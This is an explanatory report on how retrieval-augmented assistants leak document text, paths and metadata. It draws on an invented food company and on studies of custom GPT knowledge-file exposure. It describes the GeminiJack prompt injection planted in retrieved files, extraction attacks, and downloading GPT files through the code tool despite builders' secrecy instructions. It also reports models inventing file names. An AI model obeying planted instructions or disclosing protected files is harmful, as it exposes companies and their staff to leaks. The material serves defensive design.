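# Preventing retrieval-augmented language models from revealing source documents and metadata

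## How a retrieval system handles documents and what can leak

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches documents when a user asks a question, and a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, uses them to answer. Without retrieval, a model has only its training data and what the user types. Retrieval lets a company offer a chat assistant that answers from its contracts, personnel policies and meeting minutes without training a model on them. The technique dates from 2020, and companies now use it widely.

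A retrieval system can expose its documents to anyone who can ask it a question. Its reply may include a document's text, file name, folder path or internal identifier that the person has no right to see, or may simply reveal that the document exists. These leaks arise at different points in the system, so this section first explains how the system works.

### One question, step by step

Calderbrook Foods is an invented company. It is secretly negotiating to buy a competitor, Tarnside Dairy, and means to cut jobs at its own Leeds plant once the deal closes. The plan is a Word file on the company's shared drive:

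`/Board/Tarnside acquisition/Leeds redundancies March.docx`

Page four of the file contains the sentence "Consultation with the 140 affected staff will open on 9 March." But someone who sees only the file's path still learns that Calderbrook is buying Tarnside and that people in Leeds will lose their jobs in March.

A packer at the Leeds plant asks the company assistant whether she can still book leave for March. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 72 papers on RAG and privacy, divides the process into indexing, retrieval and generation. Indexing happened before she asked her question. A program split every file on the shared drive into chunks (passages of perhaps a few hundred words) and ran each chunk through an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The program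 stored the vectors in a database with the chunks and their metadata, which is data about each document such as its title, path and author.

Retrieval begins when she presses enter. Her question goes through an embedding model too, and the system looks for the stored passages closest to it. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, write the step as

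R(q, D) = Top-k { σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ)) }

where q is the question, Dᵢ is each stored text in the collection D, E is the embedding model and σ is a measure of similarity, for instance the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The system keeps the k best matches. For the packer these might be the leave policy, the Leeds shift calendar and, since it also concerns Leeds in March, a chunk of the redundancy plan.

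To generate an answer, the system gives the model a context made up of standing instructions P, the question q and the retrieved chunks R(q, D). The model then produces the answer y = F(q, R(q, D), P). Neither formula includes the person asking, so the packer and the head of human resources get the same chunks for the same question unless someone adds a permission filter, which checks the asker's access rights.

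The reply is harmless: yes, with three weeks' notice. But the assistant lists the path above as its third source, and the packer learns about the acquisition and the redundancies from that path, even though the assistant quoted nothing from the file.

### Why names and paths travel with the text

One reason to keep the path in the system is that chunking discards information that questions depend on. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) lists authorship, date and section structure among the things a document typically loses when it is split into chunks. A chunk that reads "the plant will close in the second quarter" is of little use to someone who cannot tell which plant or which year it refers to.

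So engineers attach metadata to each chunk. For the Leeds file, this would include descriptive fields (title, author, date, document type, section heading) and fields that locate it, such as the path, a web link or an internal identifier. There may also be access data: a sensitivity label like "Board only" and the list of people who can open the file, in effect a list of who knows about the deal. The retrieval system adds its own entries, such as the chunk's position in the document and its similarity score.

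Adding metadata to chunks can improve retrieval a great deal. In *Utilizing Metadata for Better Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yousuf, Xu and colleagues (2026) split 25 annual reports of American technology companies into chunks, each with a short header giving the company, form type, section and year, and tested retrieval with 120 questions. With one of their two embedding models, the share of general questions with a supporting chunk in the top five results rose from 33% to 55%. For more detailed questions, it rose from 32% to 65%. Labels help more with annual reports than they might with a varied collection, because annual reports follow a template and repeat each other's language, but plenty of other corporate paperwork is just as repetitive.

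Common tools make this the default. LlamaIndex, a widely used RAG toolkit, inserts all metadata into the text sent to both the embedding model and the language model unless the developer excludes a field, according to its manual page *Defining and Customizing Documents*. One option sets a document's identifier to its full path. A developer can also hide the file name from the language model but keep it in the embedding, which the manual recommends because names help the search. At Calderbrook, that setting would keep the path out of the language model's context, but the word "redundancies" in the file name would still bring up the file for anyone who asked about job cuts.

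Some newer assistants do without the vector database. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that searches the raw files with ordinary command-line tools and receives file paths, match counts and metadata along with the text. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard research questions, this raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 80%, from 69% with a conventional retriever, at 29% lower cost. Descriptive paths help this sort of system find documents. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) arranged one document collection in several ways and counted how often assistants had to search. They averaged 3 to 6 search turns per task in a single folder with plain file names, and 7 to 16 in a ten-level folder tree with random names. The names don't account for the whole difference, because folder depth also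 changed, but the paper does report that random names increased the share of turns spent searching. If Calderbrook gave its board folders meaningless names, searches would be slower and the board's own staff would strongly dislike the change.

### Four kinds of leak

The packer received a file path. She could have received other information from the same file, and the differences matter because a defence against one kind of leak may not prevent another.

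| Kind of leak | What the recipient gets | Example from the Leeds file |
|---|---|---|
| Copied wording | A passage of the document, word for word or nearly so | The reply contains the sentence about consultation opening on 9 March |
| Disclosed fact | Information from the document in other words | "Around 140 jobs at Leeds are at risk this spring" |
| Source identity | A title, path, author, link or identifier that picks out the document | The source list shows the full path |
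| Existence | Knowledge that the collection holds such a document | A question about Tarnside brings the reply "you do not have access to that document"; a question about some other dairy brings "nothing found" |

A filter that blocks long verbatim passages would stop the sentence about the consultation but not the paraphrase, and hiding every file name would stop neither. A single output can also belong to more than one row. The Leeds path identifies a source and also discloses two facts, because the folder names accurately describe their contents. If the path had been a string of random characters, the packer would have learned almost nothing from it.

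Of the four kinds of leak, revealing that a document exists is the subtlest and the easiest to overlook. Sometimes that is all an outsider wants to know. A trader who learns that Calderbrook holds any confidential file on Tarnside can guess the rest. A system can reveal this even without a clumsy refusal. Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy Conductor*, a design for access control in document assistants, that if a system ranks sensitive documents before it checks permissions, the order of the results can reveal information to someone who should not have it.

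Bodea and colleagues instead sort leaks by where in the pipeline they start. Dataset leakage exposes the stored original documents through unsafe storage or loose internal access. Vector database leakage exposes the embeddings and the chunks stored with them. Retrieved chunk leakage occurs when the search step retrieves private content that then reaches the answer. Answer leakage covers what the generated reply reveals, including replies that the system keeps. Prompt leakage exposes the user's own question. For example, if a Calderbrook manager asks for a draft redundancy letter for Leeds and the system stores the request, the stored request reveals the plan. The Leeds path could count under any of the first four headings, depending on where somebody detects it. Sorting leaks by origin helps an engineer decide where to put a control, but describing what the recipient has learned requires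 the four kinds in the table.

The review by Bodea and colleagues found that many papers mention leakage, but "few works describe explicitly what form of data leakage they are protecting against". A paper that counts only copied passages may report that a defence stops most leakage, even though Calderbrook's path would still leak. The review's search ended in July 2025, so newer work may be more careful.

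### Where data gets out

The answer text is the most obvious way for information to leak, and it can contain all four kinds of leak. It is hard to check in advance because the model generates new text each time.

The citation list can reveal sources separately from the model's answer. In many systems, ordinary program code builds the list from the metadata of the retrieved chunks, so instructing the model to keep file names confidential has no effect on it. The packer's third source could appear in the list even though the model did not use that chunk. Some designs give the model only an opaque reference, a meaningless label such as S2, and look up the real source elsewhere.

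Metadata can also leak less visibly, through the data that the server sends to the user's browser. LlamaIndex attaches a document's metadata to every source node, the object that represents a chunk behind the answer. If an application forwards these objects whole, the page may display only "Source 3", but anyone can read the document's path with the browser's developer tools. Excluding the path from the model's input does not remove it from the source node.

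Bodea and colleagues warn that a later query or an unauthorised user can recover generated answers from the logs, conversation histories and caches where systems keep them. If Calderbrook's log keeps the question, the retrieved chunks and the path, an engineer at an outside contractor who opens it to investigate a slow reply would see them, even if the packer saw a correct refusal.

### Who is on the receiving end

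Ordinary employees like the packer, who wanted to book a holiday, need no skill or bad intent to find documents they shouldn't see if the collection has loose permissions. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) gives the example of someone asking a company chatbot "how much does everyone get paid here?" and getting an instant answer from a system that works exactly as advertised. He also notes that companies had the same worry more than twenty years ago when they tried Google's Search Appliance for internal search. An assistant makes badly protected files easier to find, because a plain question turns up a file that nobody would have stumbled on in a folder tree.

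A curious insider who has heard a rumour about Tarnside asks about it in several ways and studies the refusals as closely as the answers. Bodea and colleagues found that most proposed remedies for dataset leakage try to keep personal data from end users, for example by redaction. They found much less attention to keeping confidential material from such insiders, who belong to the organisation but are not authorised to see it.

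If Calderbrook puts an assistant on its website and lets it search the same collection, the assistant becomes outside customers' only route to the files. These customers have no account on the company network, and some will be hostile. Tran and colleagues describe extraction attacks in which the attacker starts with no particular document in mind and uses each leaked chunk to decide what to ask next.

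An attacker can send a company a file, email or calendar invitation containing hidden instructions and wait for the system to retrieve it, without ever talking to the assistant. Researchers at Noma Labs found such a flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise and named it GeminiJack. An employee's routine search for budget documents was enough to trigger it, with no click on anything suspicious, according to Security Affairs' *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration*. Google has since fixed the flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. The employee may have been fully entitled to see the budgets, but the leak sent data to someone else.

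The user and the recipient can also be different people when there is no attacker, as when an assistant writes messages on a user's behalf. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulated 125 office tasks in which an assistant had to pass some retrieved items to a colleague or an outsider and hold back others. Nine models, of the generation from GPT-4o to GPT-5, disclosed at least one item they should have withheld in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. The model with the lowest rate also delivered only 53% of the items the recipient needed, against 95% for the model with the highest rate, so it disclosed less partly because it shared less overall.

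### A leak depends on the reader's rights

The Leeds path is a good citation for the head of human resources, who can see where an answer came from, open the file and check the figure of 140. The same path is a leak when the packer receives it. Inspecting the string can't distinguish the two cases, because they differ only in who receives it. NIST's *confidentiality* gives the standard definition as "preserving authorized restrictions" on access and disclosure, and those restrictions always apply to particular people.

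Contextual integrity, a more detailed account used by philosophers and computer scientists, describes any flow of information by five parameters: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which it may pass. For the Leeds plan, these are the plant's staff, the document store, whoever asked, an employment decision, and the board's rule of secrecy until the announcement. A flow is proper when all five fit the norms of the setting. Thornton and colleagues, who build contextual integrity into their design, point out that blocking a proper flow also violates those norms, which security discussions often overlook. An assistant that hid the path from the head of human resources would therefore be at fault too, though the failure would be less dramatic than a leak.

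Whether a system should reveal information depends on the conversation as well as the person's access rights. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) sorts requests by whether the person is entitled to the information and whether the conversation calls for it, and treats sharing as appropriate only when both are true. Suppose the head of human resources asks about parking permits while sharing her screen in a meeting, and the Leeds path appears in the sources. Every check on her account would pass, but everyone in the meeting would be able to read the path.

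What a person is entitled to see also changes over time. Once Calderbrook has announced the deal and the job cuts, the file's path reveals little that newspapers haven't already printed, even though the file is unchanged. To count leaks, a tester therefore needs a log of outputs and a record of who asked and what that person was entitled to see that day.

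## Custom GPTs and their uploaded files

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose, such as tutoring in statistics or answering questions about a product. The builder writes standing instructions, uploads reference documents and switches on tools, all without programming. OpenAI introduced custom GPTs in November 2023 and opened a public GPT Store for them two months later. OpenAI calls the uploaded documents knowledge files. A GPT can have at most 20 of them, each up to 512 megabytes, according to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*.

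Leaks are easier to count in custom GPTs than on a company's shared drive because it is fairly clear who is entitled to what. The builder wants users to get answers drawn from the uploaded files, but OpenAI's access controls allowed only the builder to download the files themselves. *When GPT Spills the Tea* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examined how well this separation held across the whole service, not just in the chat window.

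### What the researchers collected

They took the position of an outsider with an ordinary registered account, who can chat with a GPT and inspect everything the service sends to their browser.

On 17 July 2024 an automated tool searched the GPT Store for the 10,000 most common English words and saved the listing record of every GPT it found, 651,022 in total. The paper calls these records metadata, although they describe the GPT as well as its files. The researchers then held short conversations with 1,466 GPTs and saved one on-screen response from each, along with 11,820 "flows", the structured messages that pass between server and browser during a conversation. Sample messages in the paper are timestamped 13 December 2024, so this part of the data was collected about five months after the listings.

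The researchers picked the 1,000 most used GPTs and 500 at random, but could not reach 34 of them. They estimated that talking to all 651,022 would take four to six years because OpenAI limited each account to 40 prompts every three hours. Since most of the sample was popular GPTs, the percentages from the conversations describe popular GPTs better than typical ones.

The study sorts file data into seven kinds: identifier, type, count, size, title, content and the original file. Shen and colleagues treat the last three as the most sensitive, but they note that a builder who handles patients' medical records might also object to exposing an identifier. A count or type reveals that files exist, an identifier or title reveals which source they come from, and the content or original file reveals both wording and facts.

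The researchers found five routes by which this data got out.

| Route | Where the data appeared | What an outsider could get |
|---|---|---|
| Store listing | Data sent to the browser | Identifiers, types, number of files |
| Opening message of a conversation | Data sent to the browser | Identifiers, types, number, sizes, titles |
| Retrieval messages | Data sent to the browser | Identifiers, titles and the text of some files |
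| Code tool | The GPT's answer | All seven kinds, including the original file |
| Asking the GPT about its files | The GPT's answer | Everything except the original, often incomplete and sometimes invented |

### Data sent to the browser

When somebody searches the store, the server returns a record for each matching GPT, and the page displays the GPT's name and description. In July 2024, each record also contained the identifier and type of every knowledge file, which revealed how many files the GPT had. The page needed none of this information. From these records alone, Shen and colleagues found that 154,870 GPTs, or 23.79%, had knowledge files, with an average of four files each. PDFs were by far the most common type, at 406,411.

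The second route was a message that the server sent to configure the GPT when a conversation began. Its data fields listed the identifier, title, type and size of each file. The sample in the paper includes a setting that hides the message from the displayed conversation, but the browser still received it. If someone at Calderbrook had uploaded the Leeds plan to a custom GPT, any user who opened the browser's developer tools could have read the file name "Leeds redundancies March.docx". No special prompt was needed, since the researchers got the same messages when they sent a single space.

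After that, many GPTs repeatedly called a built-in search tool to fetch material from the files. Each call sent the identifier, title and text of one file to the browser. These messages exposed 55.3% of the knowledge files in the tested GPTs.

The other 44.7% of files seem to have stayed hidden mostly because of their size or format. OpenAI has not published how it prepares the files for search, but in the researchers' tests the exposed files were always the smallest ones in each GPT. Once the running total passed roughly 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the text of the remaining files no longer appeared. A two-page price list was therefore at greater risk than a textbook. Format also mattered. The messages exposed 320 of 360 Word documents in the newer .docx format but only 1,752 of 3,404 PDFs, and they included no images, videos or zip archives.

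All three routes exist because the server returns a whole record and relies on the page to show only the suitable parts. An application does the same when it forwards LlamaIndex's source nodes whole. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which ranks common software flaws, calls this excessive data exposure. It placed the flaw third in its 2019 list for application programming interfaces, which programs use to request data from a server. A secrecy instruction has no effect here, just as it has none on a citation list built by program code, and an output guard that checks the generated answer never receives the messages carrying these records.

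### Original files through the code tool

The fourth route is the most serious. Code Interpreter, an optional tool, lets a GPT write and run programs in a sandbox, a temporary computing environment isolated from the rest of the service. When a builder turned on Code Interpreter, the service placed all the knowledge files in the sandbox so the programs could use them.

OpenAI let a custom GPT's builder download a knowledge file through a direct link but showed ordinary users an error message. However, the code tool had wider permissions than the person using it, and the platform's check did not cover everything the tool could return. Security engineers call this broken access control, which ranked first in OWASP's 2021 list of web application risks.

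Shen and colleagues tested 450 randomly chosen GPTs that had knowledge files. With the code tool on, they obtained original files from 284 of 296 GPTs (95.95%), for a total of 1,177 of 1,266 files. With it off, they obtained none of the 587 files in the other 154 GPTs. Of the 12 GPTs that yielded no files with the tool on, six had a technical error that broke download links for everyone. The other six refused because their builders had instructed them to keep the files secret.

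In the July 2024 listings, 83,208 GPTs had both knowledge files and the code tool. The researchers applied the success rate from the sample and estimated that about 79,800 of these were open to this attack, with 388,656 files between them.

Two of the researchers also read 566 of the PDFs they had obtained. They classed 163 (28.8%) as infringing copyright because the files carried an explicit notice against reproduction. These included books from Springer, Elsevier and O'Reilly, training material for certification exams priced above $2,000, and internal annual forms from a listed company worth about $400 million. Such leaks can harm a publisher or employer who never knew the GPT existed.

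### File names that the models invented

The fifth route is to ask the GPT what files it has. This is an unreliable measurement because a language model can produce a plausible file name when no such file exists. A GPT for runners might well make up "Marathon training plan.pdf", since that is the kind of file it would have.

Earlier studies generally counted an attack as successful if the answer contained a file's name or content. Shen and colleagues could check the names because the opening messages and the retrieval messages independently gave the same pairs of file identifiers and titles. When they compared the titles in the GPTs' answers with this list, accuracy was 0.842 for GPTs with the code tool and 0.654 for those without it. Some GPTs named only some of their files, and others named files that did not exist. The difference in accuracy probably arises because a GPT with the code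 tool can read the file directory, whereas one without it has to assemble a list from its context.

So a tester who counts every file name in an answer as a leak will record some leaks that never happened and miss real files that the GPT left out. An unreliable list can still do damage, because a source that is right two times out of three would be useful to someone who has already heard a rumour about Tarnside.

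Three earlier studies tested attacks on custom GPTs, but none checked its results against a true list of files. In *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs*, Yu, Shu and colleagues (2023) tested 216 GPTs in the first weeks of the product and reported a 100% success rate for file leakage. Only 24 of those GPTs had files to leak, and the researchers made up to three attempts on each. In *GPT Store Mining and Analysis*, Su, Zhao and colleagues (2024) surveyed the store more broadly, including its categories and what made a GPT popular. According to Shen and colleagues, their attacks on 1,000 GPTs succeeded in 41.2% of cases. Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested 7,706 GPTs and also tried to download the original files, with little success. They attributed this to unknown problems in ChatGPT's internal systems, but Shen and colleagues later identified the obstacle as OpenAI's access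 control.

Yu and colleagues (2023) extracted files from all ten GPTs that had files but no code tool, while Shen and colleagues (2025) got nothing from 154 such GPTs. The results differ because the 2023 study counted text in the reply, such as the first 50 lines of a long document, whereas the 2025 study required a downloadable original. Turning off the code tool prevented users from downloading the original file, but the GPT could still quote from it.

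### Three secrecy instructions

The six GPTs that refused on their builders' orders suggested a cheap defence, and Shen and colleagues tested it. They took three secrecy instructions that builders had actually written:

- Instruction A is a long, formal set of rules. It declares the names and contents of the files confidential and tells the GPT to watch for indirect attempts to get at them.
- Instruction B orders a fixed refusal whenever someone asks for a list of the files, and forbids the GPT to explain how it works.
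- Instruction C is three short sentences. One bans downloading and copying files, and another limits the GPT to questions about Magento, a program for running online shops.

The researchers tested each instruction alone and with each of three ordinary system prompts, the standing instructions that give a GPT its role, for a total of twelve GPTs. They gave each GPT the same four files (two PDFs, a Word document and a plain text file), all containing stories that GPT-4o had made up for the test. They then tried to download the files through the code tool. The table shows the share of files they obtained.

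| System prompt | Instruction A | Instruction B | Instruction C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| First role | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Second role (web developer) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Third role (Socratic questioner) | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Instruction A gave full protection by itself but none once the GPT also had a role, as every real GPT does. Instruction B gave no protection by itself but full protection when combined with the first role. A builder who copies a secrecy instruction from a GPT where it works therefore has little reason to expect it to work in another.

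The results are weaker evidence of which wording is best. Shen and colleagues credit instruction C's success to its clear ban on downloading and copying, but C also confined the GPT to Magento, so a request for files would have been off topic. The experiment cannot separate the two effects. Each GPT had four files, so the 25% in the table is a single document. The paper also reports no repeated runs, and the same GPT can answer the same request differently on another try.

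Yu and colleagues gave four members of their team, all experienced in this kind of attack, up to ten attempts each to get a file from a GPT instructed to refuse file downloads. All four succeeded, needing one to eight attempts without the code tool and one to five with it. The attackers were adaptive and knew the file's name in advance, which is a fair assumption given that the server was disclosing file names.

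The six well-instructed GPTs refused in the chat to provide download links, but the researchers could still read the files' contents in the retrieval messages.

### What a builder could do and what needed OpenAI

Switching off the code tool was the most effective step a builder could take in the 2025 study. It reduced the share of GPTs from which original files were downloaded from 95.95% to zero. However, without the tool the GPT can no longer run calculations or analyse data, and OpenAI accepts some file types only when the tool is on.

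Shen and colleagues also suggest giving the files random names before uploading them, which amounts to creating opaque references by hand. The server would still send the type, number and size of the files, and their contents would be no safer.

They propose protecting the contents with decoys. The builder uploads files of random characters totalling about 100,000 tokens, so that the search tool fetches these first and the text of the real files never reaches the browser. They expect the GPT to remain as useful as before, because random text is unlikely to match anyone's question, but they report no test of the idea. They also found that the tool fetched files in order of size, smallest first, so a decoy would have to be smaller than the document it protects. A GPT can hold 20 files, which leaves room for 19 decoys beside one real document. The decoys would have to average about 5,300 tokens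 each to reach the total, so the method fails for any document shorter than that, or about 4,000 words, and short documents were already the most exposed.

Only OpenAI, not a GPT's builder, could make the complete repairs. The server would have to leave file data out of its messages unless the page needed it, instead of sending everything and relying on the browser to hide it. The access check would have to cover the code tool's output as well as the stored file.

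Results from two competing services suggest that such repairs are feasible. The researchers uploaded their four test files to bots on FlowGPT, a community site whose data passes through the same three stages of listing, messages and response. They found no file data at any stage, and the bots refused to discuss their files. On Poe, which Quora owns, they found only one of the five routes, but the bot summarised its files on request and a "View sources" button showed any user the files' titles and contents. The trials were small, and the paper does not describe sustained attempts to get past FlowGPT's refusals.

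### What OpenAI has changed since 2023

OpenAI first responded within days of the launch. By 14 November 2023, it was warning builders on the upload screen that conversations might include file contents and that users could download files when the code tool was on (The Decoder, *OpenAI's custom ChatGPTs might let users download your uploaded knowledge files*, 2023). Later that month, Yu and colleagues reported that OpenAI had tried to close another gap that let anyone request the names and sizes of a GPT's files directly from the server. The fix was narrow, since the store listings of July 2024 no longer gave file titles but the opening messages of December 2024 did.

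OpenAI also appears to have switched the code tool off by default in new GPTs. The evidence is a 2024 post on a security researcher's blog, Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, about a related fault. Different GPTs shared a user's code session, so one GPT might be able to access files that another had loaded. Many GPTs remained exposed despite the new default, as 54% of those with knowledge files in the July 2024 listings still had the tool on.

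Shen and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, which acknowledged them. Their paper does not mention a fix, and OpenAI's current instructions for builders list the limits on knowledge files but not whether users can see or download the files. The rates of 95.95% and 55.3% therefore describe the service around the end of 2024 and may be well out of date.

More recent evidence is thin. In an undated post on OpenAI's community forum, *Chat-only users can open/copy Custom GPT Knowledge files in the file panel*, a builder who had sold access to a GPT complained that customers could open its files in a panel beside the chat. If this report is accurate, customers could get the files by clicking on them, without any attack. Another builder, in *Is it expected that users can open Knowledge Base JSON files*, found that tapping a cited file in the iPhone app opened the whole document, while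 the Mac version showed only its name. That builder had tested only with the account that created the GPT, so the access may have been legitimate. Someone replying to the second post advised treating everything in a custom GPT as public and keeping private data on a separate server that returns only finished results.

OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs. Most Enterprise customers lost the ability to create new ones on 26 October 2026, and personal accounts cannot create them either. The standard retirement date is 11 December 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*. Customers with an approved deferral and workspaces under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, have until 11 February 2027. The retirement affects every ChatGPT plan, but OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* gives detailed dates only for Enterprise.

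The replacement for custom GPTs is the plugin, a package of instructions, reference files and connections to other services. Some builders will be able to move a GPT's knowledge files into a plugin. New workspace plugins start private, and the owner can share them with named colleagues or the whole workspace. When a plugin uses a connected service such as Google Drive, it can reach only what that connection permits, which for many services means the user's own account. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* does not specify whether a colleague who installs a plugin can open the files packaged inside it.

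## Citations and source fields in commercial retrieval services

Custom GPTs exposed files partly because OpenAI's server sent whole records to the user's browser. A company that builds its own assistant has more control, because its server sits between the retrieval service and the browser and can remove whatever the user shouldn't see. To do that, its developers have to know what the service returns. Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic all sell retrieval or citation features to developers, and these features differ in how much information about a source they return by default.

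### What the four services return

Suppose Calderbrook keeps its files in Google's Cloud Storage and imports them into RAG Engine, Google's retrieval service. Each chunk that a search returns has four fields, according to Google Cloud's *Retrieval and generation output of RAG Engine*: the text, a similarity score, the file's display name and `source_uri`. For an imported file, `source_uri` is the original address in Cloud Storage or Google Drive, so a chunk of the Leeds plan would arrive with something like this:

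`gs://calderbrook/Board/Tarnside acquisition/Leeds redundancies March.docx`

If Calderbrook uploaded the file directly to RAG Engine, the field would hold only the display name. This would remove the folder names that mention the acquisition, but a display name copied from the file name would still mention redundancies.

When Google's model also writes the answer, the response includes the address, name and text of the chunks, and lists which chunks support each sentence. Some chunks may not support any sentence. Google Cloud's sample has three source files and two sentences, and the second file supports neither sentence. An application that prints every source would still show that file, so a redundancy plan could be listed as a source for an answer about holidays.

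For each cited source, Amazon Bedrock returns the cited text, its location and the file's metadata, according to AWS's *RetrievedReference*. AWS's *RetrievalResultLocation* (2025) lists possible locations in Amazon's own storage, S3, and in business systems such as SharePoint, Confluence and Salesforce. A search without a generated answer returns the same three fields, and deepset, whose RAG toolkit connects to Bedrock, also lists a score. AWS's *Class*, a reference page for Ruby programmers, marks the text, location and metadata as sensitive, but this does not stop an application from forwarding them.

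For each citation, OpenAI's file search tool gives the application the file's identifier, its name and the point in the answer where the citation belongs. It includes the retrieved chunks only if the application asks for them, according to OpenAI's *File search*. A developer gets more information by searching the collection directly, without having a model write an answer. OpenAI's sample result for such a search contains a file name, a score, a chunk of text and custom attributes, including the author.

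The developer's program finds the chunks and passes them to Anthropic's model. Each chunk needs a source and a title, but Anthropic's *Search results* accepts any stable string as the source, even an internal one like `kb://article-1234`. Citations are off by default. When the developer turns them on, each citation repeats the source and title exactly as the developer supplied them.

| Field | Google RAG Engine | Amazon Bedrock | OpenAI file search | Anthropic search results |
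|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage address | Yes, for imported files | Yes | No | Only if supplied as the source |
| File name | Yes | Usually part of the address | Yes | Only if supplied |
| Identifier | No separate field | Depends on the type of location | Yes | Position in the request |
| Title | Display name | Only if in the metadata | No | Yes, as supplied |
| Score | Yes | With a plain search | On request | No |
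| Chunk text | Yes | Yes | On request | Cited passages |
| What reaches the model | Chunk text; names not specified | Chunk text; names not specified | Chunk text; names not specified | Chunk text and whatever labels the developer supplies |
| What reaches the user | Developer decides | Developer decides | Developer decides | Developer decides |

The Anthropic column describes a system with citations turned on. The other three services send their source fields without being asked.

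Developers often decide the answer in the last row by copying sample code. OpenAI's older sample for file search replaced each citation in the answer with a number and printed the matching file names underneath for any reader. The row about the model is the hardest to fill in because the documentation mostly describes output. Anthropic's *Citations*, which covers whole documents, is clearer than most. It states that the model reads a document's title and an optional context field but cannot cite from either. Until a test shows otherwise, a developer should assume that the model can repeat any name the service holds.

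Citations can also include more text than the answer used. In one of Anthropic's samples, the model writes that requests need a key, but the attached quotation also gives the limits on how many requests a customer can make, because Anthropic's search-result citations return whole blocks of text. Google likewise links a sentence to an entire chunk without marking the relevant part. If Calderbrook's assistant displayed such quotations in a pop-up, the pop-up for an answer that mentioned only "changes at Leeds" could also show the sentence about 140 staff. Splitting documents into smaller blocks reduces the amount of extra text.

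A server may also send many more sources than the page displays. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT's GPT-5.5 Instant setting 80 questions, 20 times each, and recorded the messages behind its web search. On average, an answer came with about 23 main candidate pages and cited six or seven. Over the 20 runs, a question brought up 132 different pages on average, and 44.5% of them appeared only once. These pages were public, so nothing confidential was exposed. But if a company's assistant searched private files this way and streamed the candidates to the browser, a user could collect the addresses of many uncited documents by repeating a question, and a tester who asked only once would miss most of them.

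### Whether to show the source

Named sources let readers catch models' mistakes. In May 2025 the US government published its "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health. *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report* (Tuquero, 2025) describes at least seven faulty citations in it, four of them to papers that do not exist. Reporters could establish this because the footnotes gave titles, journals and authors to look up, whereas labels such as "internal source 4" might have hidden the errors for years. One supposed lead author told reporters that the finding attributed to him overgeneralised his research.

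At Calderbrook, the head of human resources may need the path to find out whether the assistant used an old draft. If a dispute reaches a tribunal two years later, the company may have to show which document a manager relied on.

Users need to be able to open the cited document, because models sometimes cite the wrong one. In the doctoral thesis *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, Abolghasemi (2026) gave three models ten retrieved documents per question and asked them to cite the relevant ones. On ordinary search questions, only about 64% of the citations from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 were correct. Current models are surely better, but a citation is still hard to trust if nobody can open the document.

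The reasons for showing the source don't apply to the packer. She can't open the file, so its name only reveals what the board is planning and doesn't help her check anything. The company can satisfy its auditors by recording on the server which documents went into each answer, without displaying them. If Calderbrook relied on differential privacy, a mathematical bound on how much any one record can change a system's output, displaying the source would void the guarantee.

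Some papers on privacy in RAG list source citation as a protection. Citations make answers traceable, which helps an administrator find a false or planted document, but they do not limit who learns that the document exists. They therefore protect the integrity of the answers more than the secrecy of the sources.

It is sensible to decide separately for each reader whether to show a citation. But hiding the citation is a poor remedy when the answer draws on a file the reader isn't allowed to see. If the assistant tells a packer that around 140 jobs are at risk and omits the source, it has still leaked the fact, and in a way that is harder to notice. The service should have kept the redundancy plan out of the model's context when answering her.

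### Opaque references, step by step

An opaque reference lets a model cite a document without being given its name. For example, if the head of human resources asks how many people the Leeds plan affects, the model can cite the source of its answer using only the reference.

1. The search step returns three chunks that she may see. The server labels them S1, S2 and S3 and saves a private table for this one answer, in which S2 stands for the full path of the redundancy plan and the position of the chunk.
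2. The server builds the context from the labels and the chunk text. It leaves out paths, titles and authors.
3. The model writes that about 140 staff are affected and puts S2 after the sentence.
4. The server looks up every label in the answer. If the model has written S9, which the server never issued, the server deletes it and records the error.
5. For each genuine label, the server checks whether this reader may open the document at this moment.
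6. The server replaces the label with a title and link, with a neutral phrase such as "HR document", or with nothing. The browser receives only the replacement and never the table.

The check in step 5 is needed even after a permission filter in step 1, because the reader or their access can change between the two steps. The head of human resources might share the conversation with a colleague, or lose access to the board's folder before she reopens the conversation next week.

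Of the three outcomes in step 6, showing a title identifies the source, while showing a neutral phrase still reveals that a relevant document exists. "Restricted document" would be worse than "HR document" here because it reveals that something is being withheld. Showing nothing is safest, provided that the server also renumbers the remaining citations, since an attentive reader could infer from a list numbered 1, 3, 4 that a citation was removed.

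OpenAI's *Citation Formatting* recommends a similar arrangement for a different reason. The model writes a short identifier such as `turn0file0` and the developer's program turns it into a link, because models make fewer formatting errors with short, familiar labels. OpenAI's sample context puts the document's title and web address right beside the identifier, so a developer who wants to keep the source hidden has to leave out those optional lines.

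The guide also advises giving a source the same identifier every time. This helps with debugging, but it would let a curious insider see that her questions about Leeds, Tarnside and the March shift calendar all led to one hidden document. The server can instead keep a permanent identifier in its private table and issue new labels for each answer.

Step 4 needs its own code. OpenAI's instructions tell the model never to invent identifiers, but the sample program that extracts them checks only their form, accepting any string of letters, digits, hyphens and underscores. It would accept both an identifier the server never issued and `Leeds_redundancies_March`. Looking up each label in the private table catches both.

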